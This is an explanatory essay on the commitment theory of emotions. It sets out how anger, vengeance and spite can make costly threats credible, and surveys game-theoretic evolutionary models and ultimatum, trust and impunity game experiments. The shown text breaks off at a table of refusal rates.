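# Anger, vengeance and spite as commitment devices for credible punishment

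## Why would getting angry make a threat believable?

Costly punishment is harming someone in response to something they did, when doing so leaves the punisher worse off on balance at the moment of punishing. It is common. People sue at great expense over small amounts, and Pinker (1997) remarks in *How the Mind Works* that they chase refunds through so much red tape that they lose more in wages than the product was worth. Someone who thought only about what they could still gain would let most of these things go. Since the 1970s, a number of economists and biologists have argued that the anger and desire for revenge behind this apparent waste make a person's threats believable, so that the person seldom needs to carry them out. This idea is usually called the commitment theory of the emotions. Its best-known statements come from the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, who both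 built on the bargaining theory of a third economist, Thomas Schelling.

### Threats that would hurt the threatener

*Passions within Reason* (Frank, 1988) uses a stolen briefcase to show why a threat to punish may not be believable. Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones gets the briefcase back and Smith spends 60 days in jail, but the day in court costs Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so a reputation for toughness would not help deter later thieves. Pressing charges therefore leaves Jones $100 worse off than letting the theft go. Smith can work this out too, so if Smith knows that Jones is rational and selfish, Smith can take the briefcase without expecting to be prosecuted, even if Jones has threatened to go to court.

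A threat is credible if its target has good reason to believe the threatener would carry it out, and Jones has no such threat to make. Many threats are credible because the threatener would want to carry them out anyway, as when a homeowner tells a burglar that she will call the police. A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would do the threatener more harm than good. Such a threat is useful only as a deterrent, and by the time the threatener has to carry it out, it has already failed to deter.

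A bargainer can gain by giving up options when adversaries watch each other and act with an eye to the expectations they create. Schelling put this idea at the centre of the theory of bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Pinker gives the example of a buyer who values a car at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the dealer knows he would still gain by buying at $18,000. So the buyer makes a public, enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in total, so he would do better to walk away. The dealer can see this and sells at $16,000 if that price still leaves a profit.

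The bet is a commitment device, meaning anything that makes an agent do later what it would otherwise have no self-interested reason to do. Promises need such devices as much as threats do. Frank retells an example from Schelling in which a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim swears never to go to the police, but both know that nothing will hold him to this once he is free. His best hope is to tell the kidnapper a secret shameful enough for blackmail, or to let the kidnapper photograph him doing something that shameful.

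Bets, contracts and compromising photographs all rely on something outside the person making the commitment, and Jones has nothing like that. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) observe that when Schelling discussed threats, he assumed that the threatener could commit or that the target was credulous. The theory about anger is meant to fill this gap.

### Four euros, solved from the end

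The logic is easiest to check in a game small enough to solve completely. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, work through a version with four euros and whole-euro offers. They use backward induction, which means finding what the player with the last move would do, then working back to the first move, assuming each player foresees the later choices.

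The responder moves last, and she accepts any offer of 1 or more because rejecting it would leave her with 0. Only an offer of 0 leaves her indifferent. The proposer can predict this. If she would accept 0, he offers 0 and keeps all four euros. If she would reject 0, he offers 1 and keeps 3. There is no other solution unless a player randomises, and even then she never gets more than 1. She could announce in advance that she will refuse anything below 2, but the proposer can ignore this for the same reason that Smith can.

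Suppose instead that she would rather see both of them leave with nothing than accept 1, and that the proposer knows it. Offering 0 or 1 now earns him nothing, offering 2 earns him 2, and offering 3 earns him 1, so he offers 2. She accepts, and never has to make the rejection that would have cost her a euro. Akdeniz and van Veelen call such a disposition "rationally irrational". Having it raises her payoff, even though acting on it would lower her payoff, because the proposer reasons backwards and sees that she would reject a low offer.

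The same reasoning applies to demands for more than an equal split. A responder bound to refuse anything below 3 euros would get 3, since the proposer prefers one euro to none. A demand succeeds if the proposer believes it, whether or not it is fair, and the game alone gives no reason why demands should depend on wrongdoing. The responder's commitment also creates no wealth. It moves a fixed sum from one player to the other, and proposers who can choose their partners would rather deal with someone more easygoing. This limits the benefits of a fierce reputation, which is easy to miss in a game that assumes the players can't choose their partners.

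Research on this subject also uses the trust game, in which a trustor holds some money, say 3 euros, and can keep it or send it to a trustee. If the trustor sends it, the money doubles to 6 euros and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who foresees this keeps the money, and they finish with 3 and 0. If the trustor knows that the trustee is bound to return 4, the trustor sends the money and they finish with 4 and 2, which is better for both. In this game commitment does create wealth, and partner choice favours committed trustees.

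The public goods game is played by a group rather than a pair. Each member decides how much to put into a shared fund that benefits everybody. Suppose four people have 10 euros each, and the experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each euro contributed then returns only 40 cents to the giver. If all four give everything, they end up with 16 euros each, and if nobody gives, they keep their 10. But whatever the others do, each member earns more by giving nothing. Many experiments add a second stage in which members can pay to reduce one another's earnings, for instance one euro to take away three. A self-interested member has no reason to pay, at least in the final round, so the threat of punishment is as hard to believe as Jones's threat to go to court.

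### From bargaining tactic to temperament

Suppose a theft would make Jones so furious that he would give up a day's wages, or a week's, to see justice done. Smith would leave the briefcase alone if he knew this. Frank proposes that anger commits Jones in the way the $5,000 bet commits the car buyer. He describes the feeling as something like a tax on letting the matter drop, because a wronged person who does not get even has to live with the resentment. That resentment only has to bother Jones more than losing $100 would. Frank thinks people can sometimes resist the feeling, as dieters sometimes resist hunger.

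Hirshleifer (1984), *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, states the claim in its title. It was a working paper and appeared in print in 1987. That same year, Frank (1987), *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modeled the claim. Economists ordinarily take people's tastes as given, but Frank let tastes depend on how well they solve problems in which people must bind themselves to acts that will look unattractive later. The tastes that emerge differ greatly from the selfish ones in textbooks. In the preface to his book, Frank credits Schelling above all, who had sketched the same idea in a short 1978 paper, as well as George Akerlof (1983) and Hirshleifer. His own contribution, he says, was to try to explain how other people could tell that someone has such a disposition. None of the others had addressed this, and the argument does not work without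 it.

Robert Trivers had come close to this argument in his 1971 work on reciprocal altruism (the trading of favours between unrelated animals), where he proposed that anger protects people whose generosity exposes them to cheats. In Pinker's account, someone who discovers the exploitation feels indignant and responds with "moralistic aggression", breaking off the relationship and sometimes hurting the cheat. Trivers also saw that the harder case is the subtle cheat, who returns less than a fair share but enough to keep the exchange worthwhile. A victim who insists on equity risks losing the whole relationship, which is nearly the position of the responder who is offered one euro. In Trivers's setting, though, the parties may deal with each other for years, and punishing a cheat can benefit the victim by improving the cheat's later behaviour or by leading to better partners. Hirshleifer's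 and Frank's argument is meant to work even when the parties will never deal with each other again, as when Jones is leaving town.

It helps to see exactly how a feeling could alter the calculation at the last move. Dufwenberg and colleagues study a game in which the first player can either take $7 and leave $13 for the second, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. They define his frustration as the gap between the money he was expecting and the most he can still expect to get, and they write his utility (what his own preferences rank, as opposed to the cash) as

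utility = own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money

where θ measures how strongly frustration turns into a wish to hurt. Say he expected $13. After a grab the best he can get is $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting gives him 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing gives him 0. He punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, which amounts to valuing each dollar she loses at about 18 cents. It does not take much of a temper.

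But suppose he had expected her to grab. Then he expected $3 and can still get $3, so he feels no frustration and accepts, however large θ is. The same hot-tempered man may retaliate or accept depending on what he expected, and both patterns are stable. In this model, unlike in ordinary game theory, a spoken threat can therefore make retaliation credible. If she believes the threat, and he believes that she does, he comes to expect the $13, and if she then grabs, he will be angry enough to carry out the threat. The paper's experiment fits this account. The model also suggests that a hot temper doesn't always deter others, because a hot-tempered person who has learned to expect bad treatment may pose no threat.

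### What the angry person wants

Angry people need not have deterrence in mind for any of this to hold. A man who wants to hurt the person who cheated him is motivated by vengeance, the desire to harm someone because of a wrong he believes they did, and he values the harm for its own sake. (Spite also values another's loss for its own sake but needs no prior wrong.) The commitment theory offers an explanation of why humans have such motives, which is a separate question. Pinker makes the point about sympathy and gratitude, and it also applies to anger: people have the feeling because it helped their ancestors, not because they hope it will help them. Those ancestors may have been sincere too. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, draw a comparison with disgust, which kept people away from pathogens long before anyone knew that microorganisms existed. People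 still feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know it has been sterilised.

The theory requires avengers to be sincere, so it is consistent with their denying any interest in deterrence or retaliating where deterrence is pointless. A person who got angry only to deter others would stop being angry once deterrence had failed, which is when anger is needed to make them carry out the threat.

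Frank cites the Falklands War, in which Britain fought Argentina over islands of almost no economic or strategic value and spent more than it would have cost to give every islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life. If pointless retaliation counts as the mechanism misfiring and useful retaliation counts as it working, no single act of revenge can be evidence against the theory. (The Falklands War is a poor test in any case, because governments also have elections to think of.) The theory therefore needs a condition on results, which Hirshleifer (1993) gives in *The Affections and the Passions*: to survive in competition with calculating rivals, the emotional party has to come out ahead in material payoff, and feeling better does not count. Frank's opening example shows how hard this condition is to meet. The Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West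 Virginia, kept up a feud for more than 35 years in which each attack avenged the one before. Either family could have ended it by not answering the latest killing. Both were vengeful and surely knew that the other was too, but this protected neither. Vengefulness has to prevent more harm than feuds like this one cause, and formal models are needed to determine whether selection could have produced that result.

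Hirshleifer's paper also distinguishes affections, which are stable attitudes of good or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which are emotional responses to what people do. Anger here has to be a passion, because a threat gives its target a reason to behave well only if doing so prevents the harm.

### What the argument depends on

For anger to make threats credible in this way, four things have to be true:

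1. The disposition exists before the provocation.
2. It really drives people to retaliate at a cost to themselves.
3. Other people can detect it.
4. It is hard to fake.

Smith decides whether to steal Jones's briefcase based on how he expects Jones to react, so anger that nobody foresaw can't deter him. Jones must already be disposed to anger before Smith decides, and if the deterrent works, Jones never gets angry. Since nobody chooses such a disposition, Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, object to calling emotions commitment devices. They reserve the term for actions that someone takes to make a commitment stick, such as an alcoholic taping a letter of demotion to the liquor cabinet. They argue that calling anger a device splits a person into a strategist who installs the feeling and a subject who undergoes it. This seems right about individual psychology,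 but the evolutionary argument survives because it relies on natural selection, rather than the person, to produce the disposition.

Akdeniz and van Veelen's more serious worry is that emotions may be unreliable. They compare a would-be suicide bomber moved by outrage with one who has recorded a video announcing his plan, so that backing out would bring ostracism on him and his family. The outraged man may falter at the critical moment, and the man with the video is more likely to go through with it. Someone who backs out of a commitment based only on emotion has just his own feelings to face, and feelings fade. Anger that produced a scowl but faded before the threat had to be carried out would not commit anyone to anything. Akdeniz and van Veelen think the evidence shows that people do commit, since people in experiments reject unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so. They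 therefore propose to take commitment as given and then ask how people manage it. This is reasonable, but laboratory rejections are mainly evidence about whether the disposition moves people to act. They do not show that anyone could have identified the rejecters beforehand.

Anger deters people only if they can tell who is prone to it. Pinker likens uncontrollable anger to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of buried bombs that will go off automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The machine would be a perfect deterrent, except that the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. Detection need not be certain. Frank points out that a forecast of a 20% chance of rain is useful to a person planning a day outdoors. But people do need to be able to tell vindictive individuals from placid ones. If Smith knew only that half of all owners were vindictive, a placid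 owner would be as well protected as a furious one, without ever suffering the harm that comes with taking revenge.

Someone who could fake rage convincingly would deter others without the losses that come with taking revenge, and if everyone could do it, nobody would take rage seriously. Frank compares the viceroy butterfly, which escapes predators by resembling the foul-tasting monarch. If mimicry were perfect, instant and effortless, the monarch's markings would be worthless, so where the two have coexisted for a long time, he infers that copying must be slow, imperfect or take effort. He expects a similar mix among people, with some skilled pretenders always remaining. Pinker guesses that selection tied the emotions to flushing, trembling and other involuntary bodily processes, which would make them hard to fake, though he calls the idea unproven. Collins (2012), in a review of *Robert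 Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, is less persuaded. Faking looks easy to him, many psychopaths seem to manage it, and he suspects that what holds pretenders back may be the reputation they get once people catch them. If he is right, reputation is a rival explanation for believable threats, because a cold and calculating person can also build a reputation for retaliating, provided that the people who matter will hear about it.

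## Can a taste for vengeance survive natural selection?

Hirshleifer's condition was that vengeful people must come out ahead in material payoff, however satisfying they find revenge. Checking it requires a model that separates utility, which governs what people choose, from fitness, or reproductive success, which governs how many people of the same kind there will be later. These models measure fitness by material payoff. Güth and Yaari (1992), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explain Reciprocal Behavior in a Simple Strategic Game*, connected utility and fitness in what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. People act rationally on whatever preferences they have, and selection makes the preferences of those who earn more become more common.

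A taste for vengeance can spread by imitation as well as through genes. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, point out that children form their preferences partly by taking parents and peers as models. Güth and Yaari assumed that players recognise each other's preferences. Under that assumption, a temper benefits its owner almost automatically, as it did the responder in the four-euro game. It is harder to see how a temper could help when people misread one another and make mistakes.

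### Trust, betrayal and the cost of revenge

Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, study this harder case with a version of the trust game. The truster can opt out, which leaves both players with 0. If she trusts her partner and he cooperates, both get 1. If he defects, he gets 2 and she gets −1. Without punishment he would defect, so she opts out, and they forgo a joint gain of 2.

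Now suppose she can retaliate. She can lower the defector's payoff by any amount h, at a cost to herself of c for each unit of harm. After a betrayal her utility is

utility = −1 − c × h + v × ln h

where v measures her vengefulness and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term is her satisfaction at hurting him, which counts towards utility but not towards fitness. Because of the logarithm, each further bit of harm satisfies her less than the one before. An extra unit of harm costs her c and brings her about v/h in satisfaction, so she goes on until the two are equal, at h = v/c. That much harm costs her c × v/c, which is simply v. It leaves the defector with 2 − v/c. He would have had 1 by cooperating, so her temper deters him if v is greater than c.

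When c = 0.5, a truster with v = 0.8 would inflict harm of 1.6 on a defector, leaving him with 0.4. He therefore cooperates, both get 1, and she doesn't have to lose 0.8 by punishing him. A truster with v = 0.3 would inflict harm of only 0.6, leaving a defector with 1.4. That is still more than he would get by cooperating, so he defects. She ends up with −1.3, whereas with no taste for vengeance she would have ended up with −1.

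If she foresaw this she would opt out, and her mild temper would not lower her payoff if nobody made mistakes. But people make mistakes. In Friedman and Singh's examples, someone who means to keep to herself twists an ankle and has to depend on a stranger, and someone who means to cooperate oversleeps or gets stuck in traffic. The avenger in their model punishes the man stuck in traffic just as she would a cheat. Suppose everyone can read everyone else's temper, but each player does the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time. With c still at 0.5, Friedman and Singh's formulas give the following average payoffs for trusters of different tempers.

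| Vengefulness (v) | Harm she would inflict | What defecting leaves him | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.059 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.817 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.760 |

### Getting started and getting copied

Her payoff falls as her temper, v, rises from 0, jumps when v passes 0.5, and then starts to fall again, so her best temper is one just strong enough to deter. But if the population starts out placid and changes in small steps, each early increase in temper leaves those who have it worse off, and selection pushes tempers back towards 0. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the threshold problem. They suggest that vengefulness began in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly. In such groups, the prospect of future dealings already gives a partner some reason to behave,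 so a mild temper may be enough to deter. Once tempers had grown strong enough, they would also deter strangers.

The second difficulty is what they call the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly that Frank also discusses. A placid person who could pass for someone with v = 2 would win her partners' cooperation and then leave the occasional accidental betrayal unpunished. With the numbers above, she would average 0.855, compared with 0.760 for a real avenger and −0.045 for a placid person whom everyone can recognise, so selection would favour her over both.

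Fakers do best while they are rare. When viceroy butterflies, which look like bad-tasting monarchs, become common, a bird benefits from tasting any butterfly with those markings and spitting out the nasty ones. Monarchs and viceroys can then coexist if monarchs survive the tasting. Among people, the equivalent test would be to betray someone and see whether she retaliates, and each test would leave a real avenger worse off because she loses something by taking revenge. Friedman and Singh propose that social norms within small groups keep fakery in check, but they leave the problem open for large populations of strangers.

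### Where evolution could settle

The 2009 model drops the assumption that people read each other perfectly. Suppose some trusters have v = 2 and the rest have v = 0, and partners mistake one kind for the other 10% of the time. As before, c is 0.5 and the error rate is 5%.

When avengers make up no more than about 14% of trusters, there can be a settled pattern in which avengers trust, placid people try to opt out, and partners cooperate only with those who look vengeful. Avengers then have an average payoff of 0.418 and placid people −0.036, so avengers multiply. When avengers make up more than 75%, partners cooperate with everybody, because even someone who looks placid is too risky to cheat. Both types are then protected, but only avengers lower their own payoffs by punishing accidents. Placid people average 0.855 and avengers 0.760, so avengers decline.

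The 75% figure means that of every 1,000 trusters, 750 are avengers, and partners misread 75 of them as placid. Partners correctly read 225 of the 250 placid ones. So a quarter of the people who look placid are really avengers, each of whom would inflict harm of 4. Betraying someone who looks placid therefore brings an expected harm of 1, which exactly cancels the gain from defecting. A partner then does equally well whether he goes by appearances or always cooperates, so a population of partners can do some of each. If temper and misreading stay at these values, avengers and placid people earn the same, about 0.73, when partners go by appearances around 8% of the time. Avengers can therefore persist even if partners pay little attention to appearances. More attention is needed when mistakes are more frequent, because avengers then have more accidents to punish.

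Friedman and Singh also let the temper itself evolve. A fiercer avenger is easier to recognise, which helps her, but she pays more each time something goes wrong. Over a wide range of conditions they find just two long-run equilibria, meaning states in which every surviving type does equally well and no other type would do better:

- Nobody is vengeful, partners defect, and trusters stay away except by accident. This equilibrium exists whatever punishment costs and however often people err.
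- Avengers and placid people live side by side, and both gain from trust. This one requires mistakes to be fairly rare. The limit is about 23% at one level of accuracy in reading tempers and about 13% at a lower level.

Sharper perception goes with milder avengers in the second equilibrium, since they need less ferocity to stand out.

This answers the claim that the meek must always win, but it assumes a good deal. Friedman and Singh fix in advance how well people can tell tempers apart, and they assume that a fierce temper is visible. They acknowledge that a mutant who only looked fierce would upset the equilibrium with avengers. Even without mimics, that equilibrium disappears under at least one plausible assumption, that misreading declines only slowly as tempers grow. Friedman and Singh also leave open whether a population would converge on it, although their simulations seem to, on average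 over time, when they start nearby. According to the literature review in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), Heller and Mohlin (2019) later modelled deception by letting preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them.

### Avengers whom nobody can recognise

Huck and Oechssler go to the other extreme and assume that players can't see each other's tempers. In their simplified ultimatum game, the proposer either splits 2 units equally or offers a tiny amount ε and keeps the rest. Some responders accept anything, and others enjoy revenge enough to refuse ε. Proposers know how many avengers the group contains but not who they are. Everyone plays everyone else twice, once in each role.

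Avengers can multiply even though refusing low offers lowers their own payoffs, because it lowers everyone else's more and selection depends on relative payoffs. Suppose a group of ten has one avenger, the low offer is 0.1, and everybody makes it. The avenger refuses nine such offers and so gives up 0.9. As a proposer she faces nine people who accept anything, and she keeps 1.9 each time, for a total of 17.1. Each of the others collects 0.9 as a responder but has only eight offers accepted as a proposer, for a total of 16.1. Without the avenger, all ten would have earned 18. Once there are six avengers, low offers are too risky and proposers switch to equal splits.

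The first avenger gains by hurting her rivals more than herself, which is spite in the behavioural sense. Vengeance deters nobody until there are enough avengers to change what proposers do. This explanation avoids the threshold problem, because even a lone avenger has an advantage, and there is no signal for mimics to copy.

In Huck and Oechssler's mechanism, avengers have the advantage only if the group has fewer than 2/ε members, which means that the offers they refuse must be smaller than the total divided by the number of people in the group. Friedman and Singh remark that humans typically live and work in groups of dozens. In a group of 30, refusing is an advantage only for offers below about 3% of the total. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that about half of experimental responders refuse offers below 30%. To explain why people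 refuse a quarter of the total, the mechanism would need groups no larger than three. It might explain how a taste for revenge first appeared, but it hardly explains why the taste is so strong now.

The result also depends on people inheriting preferences rather than fixed moves. Huck and Oechssler ran the same game with inherited moves and got the opposite result. Suppose everyone offers equal splits and refuses low offers. Newcomers who offer equal splits but would accept anything do just as well, because nobody makes them a low offer, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, people who make low offers can enter and prosper. When people inherit preferences instead, proposers go back to low offers as soon as avengers become too few. The remaining avengers then earn more than their neighbours, and their numbers recover.

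### Responders with a record

In Nowak and colleagues' model, each player inherits two numbers: the share they offer as proposer and the smallest share they will accept as responder. The simulation has 100 players, who each propose about 50 times per generation. Those who earn more leave more offspring, who inherit both numbers with tiny random changes. The proposer may know what the responder has accepted before. When players know nothing about each other, offers and demands both fall close to zero.

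The researchers then let news of each accepted offer reach some fraction of the population. A proposer gives his usual offer or the lowest amount he knows the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. Someone who accepts a poor offer can therefore expect more poor offers from other proposers, even if she never meets the same one twice. Refusing still loses her the payoff at the time, but it gives others no evidence that she accepts poor offers. As news reaches more players, both offers and demands rise towards one half.

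In a simpler version with only two possible offers, the demanding type also needs a minimum share of the population to spread. Suppose the high offer is 40% of the total, and proposers who make high offers give, on average, 10 percentage points less to responders who would accept the low offer. Players who offer and demand the high share then beat players who offer and accept the low one if the demanding type starts with more than 30% of the population, and more information lowers this threshold.

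The even split depends partly on an assumption, however. Nowak and colleagues exclude players who would demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. Without that restriction, they note, a fully informed proposer ends up offering almost everything, since the responder's known demand now determines the split. Likewise, in the four-euro game, a responder committed to 3 euros would get 3. The model is therefore better at explaining why demands succeed than why people demand half.

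The model requires only that responders who tend to refuse low offers get better ones, whether proposers learn of this tendency through gossip or from the responder's face. Responders do not have to be prone to anger.

In *Making an Example*, Cimpeanu and Han (2020) model punishers who advertise their punishments. Players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. After punishing a defector, a punisher can give up more of her payoff to warn future opponents. Some defectors ignore the warning. Others, the fearful defectors, cooperate with that punisher but still defect against everyone else. In the illustrated case, a defector who ignores the warning gets −1 and a fearful defector gets 1. The punisher also gets 1 against a fearful defector, but loses 3 when she punishes a defector who ignores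 the warning and advertises it. Punishers and fearful defectors therefore help each other spread. In this model the advertisement always follows a real punishment, so punishers never bluff.

### How much others have to see

All these models concern particular games, which may have been chosen to suit the conclusion. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved a much more general result. For almost every game in a large class, and almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from material payoff, some degree of distortion benefits the player, provided that others can see it.

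The proof compares two effects of a small change in a player's preferences. The change moves her slightly away from her best action, which loses her almost nothing because her payoff is nearly flat around its maximum. But her opponents see that her preferences have changed and adjust their own behaviour, which usually affects her much more. If that adjustment hurts her, changing her preferences in the opposite direction would help. Selection therefore does not leave a population made up purely of people who maximise material payoff. For the same reason, a player can usually gain by sending a delegate with different preferences to play in her place.

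The useful distortion might be altruism, spite or overconfidence, depending on the game, so the theorem gives no special support to vengeance. It also assumes that players can vary their actions smoothly, so that a slight change in one person's preferences slightly changes what another does. In Friedman and Singh's game, the partner has only two choices, and a temper of 0.3 in the truster does not change his choice. Her temper therefore leaves her worse off, which is how the threshold problem arises.

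If preferences are completely hidden, the result reverses. Heifetz and colleagues cite several papers, including Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), *Evolution of Preferences*, which show that maximising material payoff is then evolutionarily stable. A disposition that nobody can detect can only lower its holder's payoff. Huck and Oechssler's avengers survive even though nobody can detect their preferences, because their groups are small enough for one person's refusals to lower everyone else's earnings.

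In most real cases, preferences are neither fully visible nor completely hidden, and the theory for these cases is less complete. Heifetz and colleagues could not prove a general theorem for noisy observation, because such games usually have too many equilibria to yield a prediction. In one example they worked through, over- and underconfident players saw each other's type with limited error, and the distortions survived. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare glimpse of an opponent's preferences can upset otherwise stable outcomes if it reveals those preferences fully. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that a nearly uninformative signal cannot upset any strict Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which anyone who changes course alone does worse), however often people receive it.

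This qualifies Frank's comparison with a rain forecast, since a forecast that is too vague changes nobody's plans. It suggests that unmistakable rage, seen occasionally, could matter more than a faint scowl that is always visible.

### The demands people actually make

A simpler explanation for the refusals seen in experiments is that they are a kind of noise. Suppose two players are dividing 10 euros. A responder who refuses 1 euro loses 1 euro, but a proposer who offers 1 when the responder would have accepted 2 loses the 8 he could have kept. Selection therefore removes stingy proposers faster than it removes fussy responders. As long as mutation or experimentation keeps producing a few fussy responders, proposers do well to offer somewhat more than the minimum. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to Be Imperfect*, and Rand and colleagues (2013) built evolutionary models in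 which this imbalance plays a part, although refusing never benefits the responder in either model.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt both models and traced most of the generosity to the way mutants enter the population. In the original models, a mutant's offer or demand is equally likely to be any amount from zero to the whole sum, so it averages half. When most of the population has offers and demands near zero, mutation alone therefore keeps raising the average. When Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed only small mutations, of at most a tenth of the sum in their version of Rand and colleagues' model, average offers and demands fell considerably.

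A modeller can raise the averages again by weakening selection, but this proves little, because the average moves to half when payoffs stop mattering, and so some strength of selection will match any average below half. Under weak selection, nearly everyone in a simulated population behaves alike at any one time, but the same population may behave very differently at different times. In real experiments, behaviour varies much more within populations and much less between them. Offers in the simulations are also almost unrelated to what responders will accept, whereas in cross-cultural experiments the two are correlated.

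The most telling comparison is between the predicted and observed distributions of demands, meaning the smallest offers responders would accept. If refusing can only hurt the responder, each higher demand should be rarer than the one below it, and the most common demand should be zero. Noise can make high demands more common, but it cannot move the peak away from zero. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies that recorded responders' demands and found that fewer people demanded less than a quarter of the total than demanded between a quarter and a half.

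They also tested the idea that responders are selfish but bad at working out what is good for them. Under one standard model of such errors, people should accept an offer of nothing half the time, since it makes no difference to them, and should accept any positive offer more often than they refuse it. Data from eleven studies in which responders reacted to an actual offer contradicted both predictions. People accepted offers of nothing significantly less than half the time, and they refused a range of low but positive offers more often than they accepted them.

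Many of these modern experimental subjects come from rich Western societies, where demands tend to be high, so their average choices are a poor guide to our ancestors' temperaments. The argument relies less on the averages than on the shape of the distribution, which a model that treats refusing as a pure loss gets wrong at any level of noise. Being the kind of person who refuses must therefore bring some advantage, at least some of the time.

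Akdeniz and van Veelen's own proposed explanation is commitment. They extend Nowak and colleagues' model so that proposers see the lowest offer a responder will accept with some fixed probability, and how proposers use this information evolves. The average minimum rises with this probability. Proposers who cannot see a responder's minimum also offer more, because more people in the population will refuse low offers. A fairly modest advantage for recognisable refusers can therefore change how everyone behaves. As in the original model, nothing stops demands at half, and the probability of being seen does not evolve.

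The distribution of demands is not enough to show that commitment is the cause, because any mechanism that rewards refusers could produce a peak above zero. Refusing might improve a responder's relative earnings in a small group, or it might bring benefits in later rounds with the same partner. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) models the second possibility, with responders who can reject low early offers in the hope of better ones later. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that repetition explains what people do in the ultimatum game, but if it does, a responder who holds out for a better offer needs patience more than anger.

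## Do people punish when they have nothing to gain, and is anger the reason?

Patience and anger can produce the same refusal. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove any future gain a patient person might be waiting for and see whether people still refuse or retaliate. The commitment theory predicts that many will. Jones, for example, was about to leave town when Smith eyed his briefcase, but under the theory he should still go to court if Smith steals it. Over the past four decades, experimenters have removed future meetings with the same partner, the chance to teach the offender a lesson, and, in some designs, even the ability to hurt the offender.

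### Strangers who will not meet again

Werner Güth and colleagues introduced the ultimatum game in 1982, and their responders turned down low offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2003). Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. The overall rate is low because most offers are fairly generous. Responders refuse offers of around 20% about half the time.

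Refusing a 20% offer costs the responder $2 when the players are dividing $10 and $200 when they are dividing $1,000. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders reject less often as the sum grows. A more recent meta-analysis, by Larney and colleagues (2019), found that stakes had no effect on what proposers offer in the ultimatum game, which doesn't contradict the finding about responders. People seem to consider how much money they would lose by retaliating. This is consistent with the theory, but it means that anger protects people least when they would lose the most by acting on it.

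Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) studied punishment in a public goods game whose players never met the same people twice. Players still paid to punish free riders, even though any improvement in the free riders' behaviour would benefit only other people. Cooperation flourished when punishment was possible and broke down without it. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and proposed that negative emotions towards free riders caused it.

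The word "altruistic" is open to dispute. A free rider costs everyone in the group money, including the punisher, so *Do humans really punish altruistically?* (Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, 2013) suggests that punishers may have been taking revenge, which would fit the commitment theory better than altruism does. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) raises a more serious difficulty. Free riders in such games find out that they were punished and may behave better afterwards, even outside the laboratory, so punishers could still be hoping to deter them. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) had partly dealt with this by delaying punishment until all interaction was over. People still punished a good deal, but their targets eventually found out.

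### Refusing when only the refuser loses

In the impunity game, a responder can refuse her share, but the proposer keeps his either way. In the private version, he never learns that she refused. Refusing costs her money and makes the split more unequal, and nobody learns anything from it.

*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) compared these games using three procedures. In the ordinary ultimatum game, 60–70% of responders refused unfair offers, such as 200 yen out of 1,000. In the impunity game, 30–40% refused, and about as many refused when the proposer would never know. Yamagishi and colleagues took this as support for the idea that emotions are commitment devices, strong enough to make people behave consistently whatever the consequences.

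Their responders could still have been thinking about the experimenter, because in two of the procedures the experimenter collected each person's sealed decision and later handed the envelope back. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, addressed this problem with 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student picked an envelope from a box and carried it into a cubicle. Most envelopes held 2 yuan and a note explaining that a proposer was keeping 8. The researchers had invented the proposers, but the students believed they were real. Students accepted by taking the money and refused by leaving it in the envelope, which they then sealed and dropped into a ballot box. An experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched some of them. The refusal rates were as follows.

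| | Proposer would learn of a refusal | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59% | 58% |
| Nobody watching | 53% | 31% |

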